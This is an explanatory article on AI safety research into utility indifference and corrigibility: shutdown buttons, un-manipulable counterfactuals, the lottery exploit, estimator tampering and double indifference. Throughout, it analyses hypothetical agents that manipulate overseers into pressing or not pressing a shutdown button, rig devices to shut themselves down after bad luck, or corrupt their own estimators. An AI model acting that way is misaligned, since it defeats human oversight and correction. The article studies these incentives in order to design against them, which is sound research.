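# Un-manipulable counterfactuals: asking an agent "what would have happened" when it can influence the answer

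## What a counterfactual query is and how an agent can exploit one

A counterfactual query is a question about what would happen, or would have happened, if some event had gone another way. For example, would the patient have recovered without the drug? Some designs in AI safety make a system's reward depend on the answer to such a question. One design rewards a machine for what it would achieve if nobody pressed its off switch. Another scores a question-answering system on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. A capable system can often influence the event that the question refers to. It may then score better by exploiting the counterfactual, which means changing what it refers to or how it comes out, than by doing its task.

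Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a remedy in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), a short post on the forum LessWrong. He suggested defining the counterfactual by a random event that the system cannot affect.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and its policy is a rule that gives its action for every history. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Researchers who train agents by trial and error usually call these numbers rewards. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The agents in this literature choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

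The probabilities in that sum depend on what the agent does, which creates a problem. In an invented example, an agent runs the packing line of a small factory. Every evening a supervisor may press a button that calls in inspectors. If she doesn't press it, the agent packs boxes and earns 2 points. If she does, the line stands idle and the agent gets 10 points, which the designers set high so that it wouldn't resist inspections. If the agent doesn't interfere, the supervisor presses the button only when a machine has a fault, which happens one evening in ten. The agent's expected utility is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

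Suppose the agent can also send the supervisor alarming messages, which lower its utility by 1 point but raise the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9. Its expected utility becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2, so it sends the messages. The machines haven't changed, and on eight of the nine evenings when the inspectors come, they have nothing to find.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies actions of this kind in a model of a shutdown button, where they lower the agent's ordinary utility and change the probability that the button is pressed. The paper cautions that such actions are not always manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that any assistant it builds obeys the programmers, which might reassure them and so make a press less likely. The agent in the factory is manipulative because it accepts a loss to shift the probability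 only because the shift itself earns points.

### Three ways to read "if she presses the button"

One might hope to solve the problem by defining "if" more precisely. Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, distinguishes three kinds of question in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*.

Conditioning, written P(y | x), means finding how often y occurs among the cases in which x occurs. For example, we might estimate how likely a disease is given a symptom. Intervening, written P(y | do(x)), means finding how likely y is if someone sets x, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. We do this when we predict what will happen if I take an aspirin. A counterfactual query is about how a past case would have gone if x had been different, given what we know about that case. An example is whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin I took.

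In the factory, the three readings give different probabilities that a machine has a fault if the supervisor presses the button. Conditioning gives a probability of 1, since she presses it only when there is a fault. Intervening gives 0.1, because a visitor who leans on the button doesn't break any machines. The counterfactual reading, applied to last Tuesday, when she didn't press the button, gives 0, because there was no fault that day and pressing the button wouldn't have caused one.

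Now let the agent send its messages.

| Probability of a fault, if the supervisor presses | Agent stays quiet | Agent persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a press | 1 | 1/9, about 0.11 |
| Intervening to press | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Looking back at an evening without a press | 0 | 0 |

An agent that earns points for a low fault rate "on evenings when the supervisor presses the button" can cut that rate from 100% to 11% without repairing any machines. It does this by getting the supervisor to press the button on evenings without faults too.

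Persuasion does not change the other two rows, but building the reward on either is difficult because nobody observes them directly. Pearl points out that a shop cannot work out from sales figures alone what would happen if it doubled its prices. Even a controlled experiment does not settle a retrospective question, because one cannot run it again on the same people without the drug. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which the effect of a general policy differs from the effect in a particular case. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. A general policy of guessing tails instead of heads would not change your expected winnings, but guessing tails on this flip would have made you $10,000 richer. They write that answering retrospective questions usually takes stronger assumptions, often ones that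 no data can test. A reward built on the answer depends on the same assumptions.

Statisticians typically randomise to learn the effect of an intervention from observation. If a coin decides which patients receive a drug, those patients don't differ systematically from the rest, so conditioning on treatment gives the same average as intervening to treat. Armstrong's proposal has the same structure, although he does not present it that way. Unlike Pearl's, his "counterfactual" is an ordinary condition on a random event, chosen so that conditioning on it introduces no bias.

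### Biasable and unbiasable events

In a variant of the factory example, a coin toss decides whether the inspectors come, instead of the supervisor. Somebody tosses the coin in the morning, seals it in a box, and opens the box in the evening. The inspectors come only if the coin shows heads. The chance of heads is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so staying quiet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points and sending messages is worth 5. The agent therefore stays quiet.

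Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make the difference between the button and the coin exact. For an event X, they define an indicator I_X that assigns to each complete history h_n a number between 0 and 1, the probability that X happened in that history. Partway through, after a history h, the agent can work out the expected value of the indicator under any policy π:

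I_X^π(h) = Σ I_X(h_n) · μ(h_n | h, π)

The sum runs over all complete histories, and μ(h_n | h, π) is the probability that h_n is how things end, given the history so far and the policy. The event X is unbiasable if, for every history h and every two policies π and π′,

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h).

An event that fails the test is biasable. (Armstrong and O'Rourke also use "riggable" and "unriggable".) The button press fails because, at the start of the evening, its expected value is 0.1 under the quiet policy and 0.9 under the persuading one, and one such pair is enough. The coin passes because its expected value is 0.5 under every policy before anyone opens the box, and afterwards it is the same under every policy, either 0 or 1. So the probability of an unbiasable event can change as the agent learns things, but it cannot depend on what the agent does later.

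If an agent's reward is R₁ when X happens and R₀ when it doesn't, and X is unbiasable, the agent has no motive to tamper with the chance of X. For example, if X is a coin landing heads, the agent might be 8 points better off with heads than with tails, but it can't make heads more likely.

An agent can still exploit a learning process even when it cannot change the probability of each reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side and, normally, its reward. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it earns a point when its own side loses. The chance that its goal is "white wins" is one half either way, so the process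 counts as unbiasable. The agent still makes the swap because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

For this reason Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that lie outside the agent's control. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what that was. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise what somebody would have written in the coming hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note doesn't help, because the agent's own note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. That last instruction is a counterfactual query, and it works in principle, but someone still has to find out what the note would have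 said.

### Armstrong's recipe

The sealed coin stopped the persuasion, but it also removed the supervisor's say in when the inspectors come. Armstrong's 2015 method lets her keep that say.

The designer first finds a random event X that the AI cannot manipulate. Armstrong suggests using a well-defined chaotic process, the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process, or something connected with the AI's own decisions, set up so that the AI cannot access the information. The designer then arranges the world so that the outcome people care about actually depends on X. For example, a system's answer might be erased unread for one value of X, or a change to the AI's utility might go ahead only for one value. The counterfactual is the other value. In Armstrong's convention, X=1 is almost certain and stands for the normal course of events, while X=0 is the rare alternative, so "what would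 have happened otherwise" means "what happens if X=0".

In a comment under the post, Armstrong applied this to a button that is supposed to change what the agent pursues. He would have the button take effect only if someone presses it *and* X=1, rather than conditioning on "nobody pressed the button". In the factory, the inspectors would come if the supervisor presses the button and X=1. If the chance of X=0 is one in a thousand, her button works on 999 evenings out of 1,000.

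Suppose the agent now earns points only when X=0. Its expected utility under a policy π is

P(X=0) × (expected points under π, given X=0).

When X=0, the inspectors stay away regardless, so a quiet agent earns 2 points by packing boxes and a persuading agent ends up with 1. Multiplying by P(X=0) = 0.001 gives 0.002 and 0.001. Because P(X=0) is the same under every policy, it cannot change their order, and the agent behaves as it would if X=0 were certain. If the condition were "the supervisor does not press" instead of X=0, its probability would depend on the policy. It would be 0.9 for a quiet agent and higher for one that talked her out of pressing, which would bring back the exploit.

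### What the random event has to satisfy

The recipe works only under conditions, and the brief post does not spell all of them out. Three matter most.

The agent must not be able to influence X. At a minimum, X must be unbiasable, and the chess example shows that the agent must also be unable to change which consequences follow from X. Armstrong's sources for X differ in how well they meet these requirements. Chaotic processes are sensitive to small disturbances, so an agent acting nearby may well change the outcome, although it cannot steer the outcome if it cannot predict it. The agent cannot influence a result recorded last week, but it may be able to read the record.

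The agent must therefore not learn X too early. The definition of an unbiasable event allows it to, since an agent that looks into the box early doesn't change any probabilities by what it does next. But if the factory agent finds out at noon that X=1, as it nearly always would, its expected points are zero under every policy, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer any action. Armstrong (2010) met a related problem in *Utility indifference*, which adjusts an agent's utility so that it expects the same amount whichever way an event turns out. The adjustment uses the expected utility in the X=0 worlds, so if the agent works out beforehand that X=0 is impossible, the calculation may have to divide zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommended something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant until it happens, over an event that is random only in the sense that the agent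 is ignorant of it. His second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

Finally, the world with X=0 has to be ordinary in every other respect. Suppose X=0 is the event that a storm cuts the line to the inspectors' office. No packing agent can cause a storm, so the event is unbiasable, but evenings with a storm differ from other evenings in many ways besides the missing inspectors, and the agent would be planning for storms. Rarity can cause a similar problem even when X itself brings no other differences. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to the post, asked what people do when a button that practically never fails does fail. He thought they probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. He also warned that an agent reasoning from an extremely improbable event may form strange beliefs about the world it is in, which limits how small the chance of X=0 can safely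 be. The designer wants that chance to be tiny so that the button nearly always works, but the recipe gives no way to choose how small to make it.

### An outside event, not the agent's own choice

Decision theorists also use "counterfactual" for what an agent imagines would happen if it took each of the actions it is choosing between. Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, first read the post that way, and he and Christiano objected that using a random event for that purpose commits the agent to causal decision theory, one of several rival accounts of rational choice. Armstrong answered that he meant "an event (possibly a past event)" outside the agent's decision that could have turned out differently. In the factory, "what if the coin had landed tails?" is a question about such an event, because the coin has no connection with the agent's reasoning. "What if I had sent no messages?"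 is not, because the decision to send messages is a product of that reasoning. Anyone who imagines a different decision must also say what else would have been different, such as whether an identical agent on the next line would also have sent none.

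## A shutdown button: exploiting the condition that it is not pressed

The factory is a small version of a problem that Soares and colleagues set out in *Corrigibility*. An agent pursues a utility function u, its programmers' first attempt to write down what they want. Since u may contain mistakes, the programmers keep a button. If they press it, the agent should drop u and pursue another utility function, v, which rewards it for shutting down safely. The agent should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and any machines or programs it builds should obey the button too. As long as nobody presses the button, the agent should maximise u. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, announced the paper in October 2014 in a notice titled *New paper*. Armstrong, the fourth author, posted his recipe four months later.

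### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Suppose the agent gets a fixed number of points, c, when someone presses the button. In the factory c was 10, and the agent gave up a point to persuade the supervisor to press. It would do the same for any c above 3.25, and it would give up a point to disconnect the button for any c below −8. Between those two values it leaves the button alone, but only because it would lose a whole point by interfering. If it would lose only 0.01 points, c would have to be between 1.9 and 2.0125 for the agent to leave the button alone. If it would lose nothing, c would have to be exactly 2, which is what the agent earns by packing boxes.

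Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent that can change the chance of a press by giving something up will do so to prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough. An agent that wants a press but cannot reach the button is potentially very dangerous, because it might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

Any fixed number also soon becomes wrong, because the amount of u the agent expects changes. An agent that suddenly becomes rich expects much more from u than before, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. An agent whose project has just collapsed expects less, so it has a reason to get the button pressed.

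If the programmers penalise deception, the agent still gains by influencing them, so it has a reason to look for ways to do so that their definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues consider a system that runs such a search unsafe, even if its builders expect the search to fail. They want a design in which the agent has nothing to gain by searching.

### The compensatory term

Their candidate is a variation on Armstrong's utility indifference. Write s=1 if the programmers press the button and s=0 if they don't, and let a be the action that the agent takes beforehand. E[u | s=0; a] is the average of u over the cases in which the agent does a and nobody presses. The agent's utility U is then

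U = u, if s=0

U = v − E[v | s=1; a] + E[u | s=0; a], if s=1.

The two averages make up the compensatory term. Subtracting the first removes what the agent could expect to gain from v by causing a press. Adding the second gives the agent what it would have expected from u without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one.

The averages can be calculated even though they depend on what the agent does after a press, which depends on U, which contains the averages. By the time somebody presses the button, the agent has already done a, so the compensatory term is a fixed number. Adding it to every remaining option doesn't change which option is best, so the agent does whatever maximises v. One can work out that choice first and then calculate the averages from it. This also means that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button.

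To find out what the agent does before that point, split its expected utility into the two cases:

E[U; a] = P(s=0; a) · E[U | s=0; a] + P(s=1; a) · E[U | s=1; a].

If nobody presses, U is simply u:

E[U | s=0; a] = E[u | s=0; a].

If somebody presses, the average of v cancels:

E[U | s=1; a] = E[v | s=1; a] − E[v | s=1; a] + E[u | s=0; a] = E[u | s=0; a].

Both cases have the same value, and their probabilities add up to 1, so

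E[U; a] = E[u | s=0; a].

The chance of a press no longer affects how the agent values its actions. In the factory, packing boxes quietly is now worth 2 points and sending alarming messages is worth 1, however many points an inspection brings. The agent will not accept any loss in u just to make a press more or less likely.

This leaves the expected value of u *given that nobody presses*, so the agent plans as if a press will never come. That causes problems even when the agent isn't trying to exploit anything. Suppose it is writing software for the cranes on a building site. Making the cranes stop when someone presses the button would lower u by 0.01 points. Leaving that feature out would lower v by 1,000 points if someone pressed. The agent leaves it out, because the average of v that the formula subtracts would also be 1,000 points lower. The two drops cancel, and the agent keeps its 0.01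 points. Soares and colleagues think this defect may be hard to repair, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

### The lottery exploit

The agent can also manipulate the condition "nobody presses". A lottery ticket costs 1 point, pays 1,000,000 points and wins once in ten million draws. Its true expected gain is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 − 1 = −0.9 points. The agent could do honest work worth 100 points, or it could buy the ticket and build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins.

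With the device in place, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket has won, so the average of u over the cases without a press is 1,000,000 − 1 = 999,999.

| Plan | True expected gain in u | Value to the agent, E[u given no press] |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 100 | 100 |
| Ticket alone | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Ticket and device | −0.9 | 999,999 |

So the agent buys the ticket and builds the device, and in all but one of ten million draws the agent loses its point and shuts itself down.

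The agent knows that the ticket will almost certainly lose, but when it does, the button is pressed and the agent receives the compensatory term in U. That term includes the 999,999 because it uses the average of u over the cases without a press, and the agent has arranged for the button to stay unpressed only when the ticket wins. The agent therefore gets full credit for a prize it had little chance of winning.

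Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the paper's authors, calls such a plan an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that makes very unlikely events happen. An agent with the 2015 formula acts as if it had such an engine, because for any outcome it wants, however improbable, it can arrange to press the button if that outcome fails to occur.

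The device must be reliable. If it failed to press after one losing draw in 1,000, most cases without a press would be losses the device had missed. The plan would then be worth only about 99 points, and the agent would prefer the honest work. If it failed once in a million, the plan would be worth about 91,000. The agent therefore has a reason to develop a dependable way to shut itself down after bad luck.

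The agent need not build anything if it can rely on the programmers to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people press the button in just those cases. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 points of u on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, and building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises the value to 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads. The incentive also works in the opposite direction. If there is already an arm that presses on heads, the only case without a press is tails, which is worth nothing, so the agent removes the arm. If people tended to shut the agent down after what it regards as good news, it would have the same kind of reason to change the people.

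Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to the advice of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect after learning that one has taken it. The philosopher David Lewis objected that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might do better than conditioning, but leave the details to future work. A commenter with the username jessicata, replying to Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, also attributed the problem to the evidential version of utility indifference and said that the causal version doesn't have it. The lottery example supports this. If one intervenes to hold the button up, instead of conditioning on its staying up, the ticket still loses almost every time. The plan is then worth −0.9, so the agent does the honest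 work.

### Tampering with the compensatory term

The lottery agent estimates every probability correctly, but Armstrong's *Double indifference is better indifference* (2016) later described an exploit in which the agent corrupts its own estimates. The compensatory term is a difference between two expectations, which the agent itself must calculate when it changes from u to v. An agent that sees the change coming can gain by first altering its estimator, the part that calculates expectations. It gains most from an estimator that puts the expected value of u too high and that of v too low.

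Armstrong's *Example of double indifference* (2017) illustrates this with a coin toss. The agent starts with u, which gives 1 point for heads. Before the toss, its programmers will switch it to v, which gives 1 point for tails. The agent's present estimator assigns heads a probability of one half, so u and v both have an expected value of 0.5. The compensatory term is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the agent expects 0.5 points in total.

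Before the switch, the agent may replace this estimator with one that is certain of heads. The new estimator values u at 1 and v at 0, so the compensatory term becomes 1. The present estimator predicts this extra point and still expects 0.5 from the toss itself, for a total of 1.5, so the agent deliberately adopts the less accurate estimator.

The agent must go on making decisions with the damaged estimator, but this deters it from corrupting the estimator only if bad decisions lose it more than the inflated compensation brings in. Armstrong tests this by adding a side bet on tails after the switch. Suppose the bet requires a stake of 0.2 points and returns 1 point on tails. With the fair estimator, the agent accepts the bet, for an expected gain of 0.3. With the estimator that is certain of heads, it declines. Keeping the fair estimator is now worth 0.8, but corrupting it is still worth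 1.5, so the agent still corrupts it.

### Double indifference

Armstrong's repair applies compensation again, this time to changes of estimator. He wanted to remove only the gain that comes through the compensatory terms, because an agent wholly indifferent to changes of estimator would have no reason to adopt a better one.

Armstrong's first attempt, *Double Corrigibility* (2016), adds a payment whenever the agent replaces its estimator. The payment equals the old estimator's estimate of total compensation if it stays in place, minus its estimate of the total after the replacement. (Armstrong used "corrigibility" there for what this literature usually calls utility indifference. MIRI replied, asking him to keep the word for the broader problem.) He soon replaced this version with one that treats later payments more carefully.

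In the later version, call the ordinary compensatory term C and the payment for changing estimators D. When the agent changes its estimator, the old estimator calculates

D = − (all later C and D it expects the agent to receive) + (the later C terms as it would value them itself).

The first part cancels the compensation the agent would receive under the new estimator. The second part replaces it with compensation calculated using the old estimator, so the agent remains indifferent to the switch from u to v.

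For the estimator that is certain of heads, the fair estimator expects a later C of 1, but its own estimate of that term would be 0. D is therefore −1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the extra point. Without the side bet, both estimators lead to a total of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them. With the bet, corrupting the estimator is worth 0.5 and keeping the fair one is worth 0.8, so the agent keeps the fair one.

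Armstrong also checks an estimator that is better than the present one but slightly biased: it always recognises heads in advance but mistakes tails for heads one time in 50. It takes the side bet only when it predicts tails, which raises the expected value of v to 0.892. Its bias towards heads produces an unearned C of 0.02, which D removes.

| Estimator after the change | Expected v | C | Total without D | D | Total with D |
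|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (no change) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Certain of heads | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nearly accurate | 0.892 | 0.02 | 0.912 | −0.02 | 0.892 |

The fair estimator calculates all these values using the side bet described above. The agent picks the worst of the three estimators without D and the best with D.

The formula has to subtract later D payments as well as later C terms, or the agent could earn points by changing its estimator and changing it back. Suppose the agent replaced the fair estimator with one certain of heads, then changed back before the switch to v. The estimator certain of heads would calculate D for the change back. It would put the later C at 1 but predict that the fair estimator would put it at 0, so the agent would receive a point for changing back. Under the full formula, the fair estimator subtracts that expected point when it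 calculates D for the first change. Each D depends only on later payments, so the definition is not circular, but the sums might not converge to a finite value if the agent's life is long enough. Armstrong notes that they do converge when the utilities are bounded and the number of possible changes is finite, and leaves the general case open.

Armstrong calls a series of estimators "sequentially unbiased" if each estimator's expectation of its successors' estimates equals its own estimate. An agent that changes its probabilities only by standard Bayesian updating on evidence has this property. For such agents D is always zero, so ordinary indifference is enough. Replacing the fair estimator with the one that is certain of heads violates the condition, because the probability of heads is then sure to change from 0.5 to 1.

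Where D does matter, it is only as accurate as the estimator that calculates it. That estimator must predict what other estimators will estimate, including ones more capable than itself, and D removes only the profits that it can predict. If the estimator is badly wrong to begin with, the agent will still use it to judge every proposed replacement.

D also does not stop the lottery exploit, in which the agent never changes its estimator. A commenter under *Double indifference is better indifference* gave the example of an agent that builds a helper and then goes dormant. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material at random and makes one paperclip from each. The first agent's u counts paperclips, and pressing the button makes it count staples instead. Under the first plan, the helper never presses, and the expected number of paperclips is 5.5. Under the second, it presses whenever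 it receives 5 units or fewer. The average over the remaining cases is then 8, so a compensatory term based on those cases makes the second plan better. Armstrong replied that his own proposal lets the change of utility fail at random after a press and bases the compensation on those failures, which reduces the value of the second plan to 5.5.

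## A shutdown signal that may fail at random

The random failure that Armstrong described to the commenter goes back to his 2010 paper on utility indifference. In it, he imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who will detonate explosives to destroy it at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong wanted an AI that had no reason to do this. The designers could try to make being blown up worth exactly as much to the AI as defecting successfully, but they would need to know how much it gains by defecting, and if they knew that, they could simply remove the gain.

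He suggested placing a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the guard and the explosives. If X=1, which is nearly certain, the guard's signal sets them off. If X=0, nothing happens. The designers then adjust the AI's utility so that it doesn't care which value X takes, and they can do this without understanding the rest of its utility function.

### The 2010 definition

Take two sets of possible worlds, S and T, that do not overlap. Let U(S) be the average utility of the worlds in S, weighted by their probabilities, and U(T) the same for T. Armstrong calls a utility function indifferent between S and T if

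U(S) = U(T).

An agent with such a utility function gains nothing by making S more likely at the expense of T.

To build one, Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups that share the same history up to X. Each group E splits into E₁, where X=1, and E₀, where X=0. The adjusted utility of a world w is then

u*(w) = u(w), if X=0 or X never takes place

u*(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), if X=1.

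The average of u* over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). So the agent is indifferent between E₁ and E₀, whatever happened before X.

Suppose the guard is certain to press the detonator, and the AI would earn 40 points if it survived and none if it didn't. It can cut the wires beforehand, losing 1 point and keeping 39 whatever the value of X. If the probability that X=1 is 0.999999, leaving the wires alone is worth only 0.00004 points under u, so the AI cuts them. Under u*, the X=1 worlds are worth as much as the X=0 worlds, so leaving the wires alone is worth 40 points. Since cutting them is still worth 39, the AI leaves them alone.

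Armstrong proves that before X takes place, the agent's decisions do not depend on the probability of X=1. The agent therefore acts as if X=0 were certain, that is, as if the explosives were duds. A commenter under his post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that this might not help much, because the guard may have other ways to stop the AI, such as phoning the power plant, and the AI still has a reason to counter those. It might appear cooperative until it could survive all of them. Armstrong agreed that the explosives might make little difference, but he thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

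A commenter also raised an early form of the lottery exploit. A player loses 1 point with a probability of 99% and wins 99 points with a probability of 1%, and arranges to be killed after a loss. Armstrong replied that the player can only arrange for someone to set off the detonator. By then the draw is over, so the group E contains only worlds in which the player has lost, and the player gets −1 whether X is 1 or 0. The plan is worth 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, the same as playing without it. The commenter accepted the answer. The formula in *Corrigibility* is open to the exploit because it compares a press with no press, rather than two outcomes of a random event that follows the press.

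### A press that may not get through

Benja Fallenstein, one of the authors of *Corrigibility*, put the random event back into that paper's model. As before, the agent takes an action a, and s=1 means that somebody then presses the button. Now x=1 means that the signal gets through, and the agent switches from u to v only if s=1 and x=1. Its utility is

U = u, if s=0 or x=0

U = v − E[v | s=1, x=1; a] + E[u | s=1, x=0; a], if s=1 and x=1.

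Armstrong's note *Indifference utility functions* gives the same formula in different notation, with a small chance ε that the change of utility fails after a press. The compensatory term now contains the average of u over the cases in which somebody presses and the signal fails, instead of the average over the cases without a press.

To see how the agent chooses a, split its expected utility by whether somebody presses, as for the earlier formula. If nobody presses, U is simply u. If somebody presses and the signal fails, U is again u, with an average of E[u | s=1, x=0; a]. If the signal gets through, the average of v cancels as before and leaves the same amount. Weighting the cases by the chance of a press gives

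E[U; a] = P(s=0; a) · E[u | s=0; a] + P(s=1; a) · E[u | s=1, x=0; a].

This is the value that an ordinary u-maximiser would calculate if it replaced the true probabilities with the distribution

q(·; a) = P(s=0; a) · P(· | s=0; a) + P(s=1; a) · P(· | s=1, x=0; a).

Suppose the chance of a press is 0.1 and the signal gets through with a probability of 0.999999.

| Case | True probability | Weight in q |
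|---|---|---|
| No press, x=1 | 0.8999991 | 0.8999991 |
| No press, x=0 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 |
| Press, x=1 | 0.0999999 | 0 |
| Press, x=0 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

The distribution q gives zero probability to the case in which a button press works and multiplies the probability of the case in which it fails, here by a million, so that the total probability of a press stays the same. An agent with Fallenstein's formula therefore expects presses as often as they really occur but plans as if they never work, whereas the 2015 agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

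This removes the lottery exploit. The device still presses the button after every losing draw, but q now includes those losses at their full weight, as losses followed by a failed press. The plan is worth 0.0000001 × 999,999 − 0.9999999 × 1 = −0.9, which is its true expected gain, so the agent does the honest work.

The exploit returns if the agent can influence x. The agent first makes sure that somebody presses the button, then builds a device that makes the signal get through unless the ticket wins. The signal fails only after a win, so the average of u over the failures is 999,999, and the agent buys the ticket.

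Fallenstein therefore considered the case in which x is independent of everything else, so that its probability is the same whatever the agent does, whether or not anybody presses the button, and whatever else the agent observes. Fallenstein saw no way to set up the exploit under this assumption, but was unsure whether one could prove it impossible.

In this simple model, a short calculation does rule out the original version. Let y be something else the agent observes, such as the result of the draw. The weight that q gives to y together with a press is

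P(s=1; a) · P(y | s=1, x=0; a).

If x is independent, then learning that x=0 doesn't change the probability of y, so this equals P(s=1; a) · P(y | s=1; a), which is the true probability. The agent therefore can't make a winning ticket look more likely than it is, and its plans are distorted only where x itself affects the outcome.

### The losing bet

One such case is a bet on x. In Fallenstein's example, the agent promises a businessperson that it will have its button pressed, and bets everything it owns, at ten-to-one odds, that the signal will fail. The businessperson accepts, knowing that the signal almost never fails.

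Let the agent stake 100 points to win 1,000, with a probability of 0.999999 that the signal gets through. Its true expected gain is

0.000001 × 1,000 − 0.999999 × 100 = −99.9989.

The businessperson expects to gain the same 99.9989. But once the agent has made sure the button will be pressed, q gives the failure a weight of 1, so the agent values the bet at 1,000. Even when the agent loses, the compensatory term adds the value of the prize, because that term contains the average of u over the failures, and the agent wins in all of those. The agent will therefore accept any stake, as long as the prize for a failure is worth something.

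The bet also changes how the agent treats the button. If nobody presses the button, q doesn't change the probability of x, and the agent can see that the bet is bad.

| Plan | True expected gain | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet, and prevent any press | −99.9989 | −99.9989 |
| Bet, and leave the button alone (0.1 chance of a press) | −99.9989 | about 10 |
| Bet, and make sure of a press | −99.9989 | 1,000 |

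So the agent would give up almost 990 points to turn a 10% chance of a press into a certainty. The formula makes the agent indifferent to whether the signal gets through after a press, but not to the press itself. A press that does nothing usually hardly affects u, but with the bet in place it affects u a great deal, so the agent again has a reason to get its button pressed.

In his 2010 exchange with the commenter, Armstrong wrote that a reward promised for X=0 counts towards the agent's utility even if X=1, while a reward promised for X=1 doesn't count at all. He took this to mean that promises made before X takes place don't break indifference, but the same asymmetry makes the losing bet attractive to the agent.

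*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* finds the same fault in a related design. A rare random event either blocks the button or presses it automatically, and the agent's utility depends only on those rare cases. The agent then acts as if the button's position did not depend on whether a person pushes it, and accepts bets that make sense only on that assumption. According to the post, this happens because the agent ignores the cases that make up nearly all of the actual probability. The post leaves open whether any version of indifference avoids the fault.

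### Ignoring an outcome without denying it

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this way of betting "effective disbelief" and treat it as something a designer might want. An agent that bets on tails at any odds might believe that heads is impossible, or it might think the coin is fair but have a utility function in which nothing counts if the coin lands heads, including its losses. Its bets would be the same in both cases.

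The second kind of agent is easy to define. Let X stand for the event it should ignore, and let I_X be 1 if X happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with reward R gets the new reward (1 − I_X)R, which is zero whenever X happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if X is unbiasable, an agent with the reward

R′ = c · I_X + (1 − I_X) · R

behaves like one that maximises R as if X were impossible, for any constant c. The constant adds c · P(X) to the expected reward, and since no policy can change P(X), it adds the same amount to every policy.

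If the ignored event is x=1, the agent's loss of 100 in the bet disappears and the prize keeps its true probability. The bet is then worth 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001, so the agent accepts it whether or not anybody presses. Under Fallenstein's formula, the agent ignores a narrower event, in which somebody presses and the signal gets through. The theorem does not cover this event, because an agent that can influence the press can change the event's probability. A constant c would then be a fixed reward for shutdown, which would give the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press. The compensatory term avoids this by changing with the action a.

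Christiano commented on Armstrong's 2015 post that an agent behaves the same whether it falsely believes X is impossible or merely ignores it, so he saw little point in distinguishing the two. Armstrong had argued for the distinction in 2010, when a commenter suggested setting the prior probability of every X=1 world to zero instead of adjusting the utility. He replied that the AI would then believe impossible things and might work out that people had tampered with its probabilities, and why. After X=1, it would also know that an impossible event had happened, which he thought was "probably not a healthy thing for an AI". An agent with an adjusted utility function has no false belief to correct, since it expects X=1 with a probability of 0.999999 and isn't surprised when it happens.

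An agent that ignores X responds oddly to evidence about X. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a coin that has already landed and a witness who is about to announce the result. Suppose the coin is fair, the witness is right nine times in ten, and the agent ignores heads. Each announcement has a true probability of 0.5. If the witness announces tails, the chance that the coin shows tails is 0.9, so the agent gives this case a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the witness announces heads, the chance of tails is 0.1, and the weight is 0.05. The agent therefore gives a tails announcement nine times the weight of a heads announcement, as if it were sure of tails and thought the witness 90% reliable. If the witness announces heads, the agent keeps betting on tails, because it cares only about the cases in which the witness is wrong.

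The agent's behavior once it is certain of the outcome depends on the design. With the reward (1 − I_X)R, an agent that knows X has happened has no reason to prefer one action over another. The factory agent is in this position when it learns at noon that X=1.

Under Fallenstein's formula, the agent learns s and x at the same time. If somebody has pressed the button and the signal has arrived, the agent maximises v and shuts down, losing 100 points if it made the bet. If the signal has failed, the agent continues to maximise u and collects the 1,000 points.

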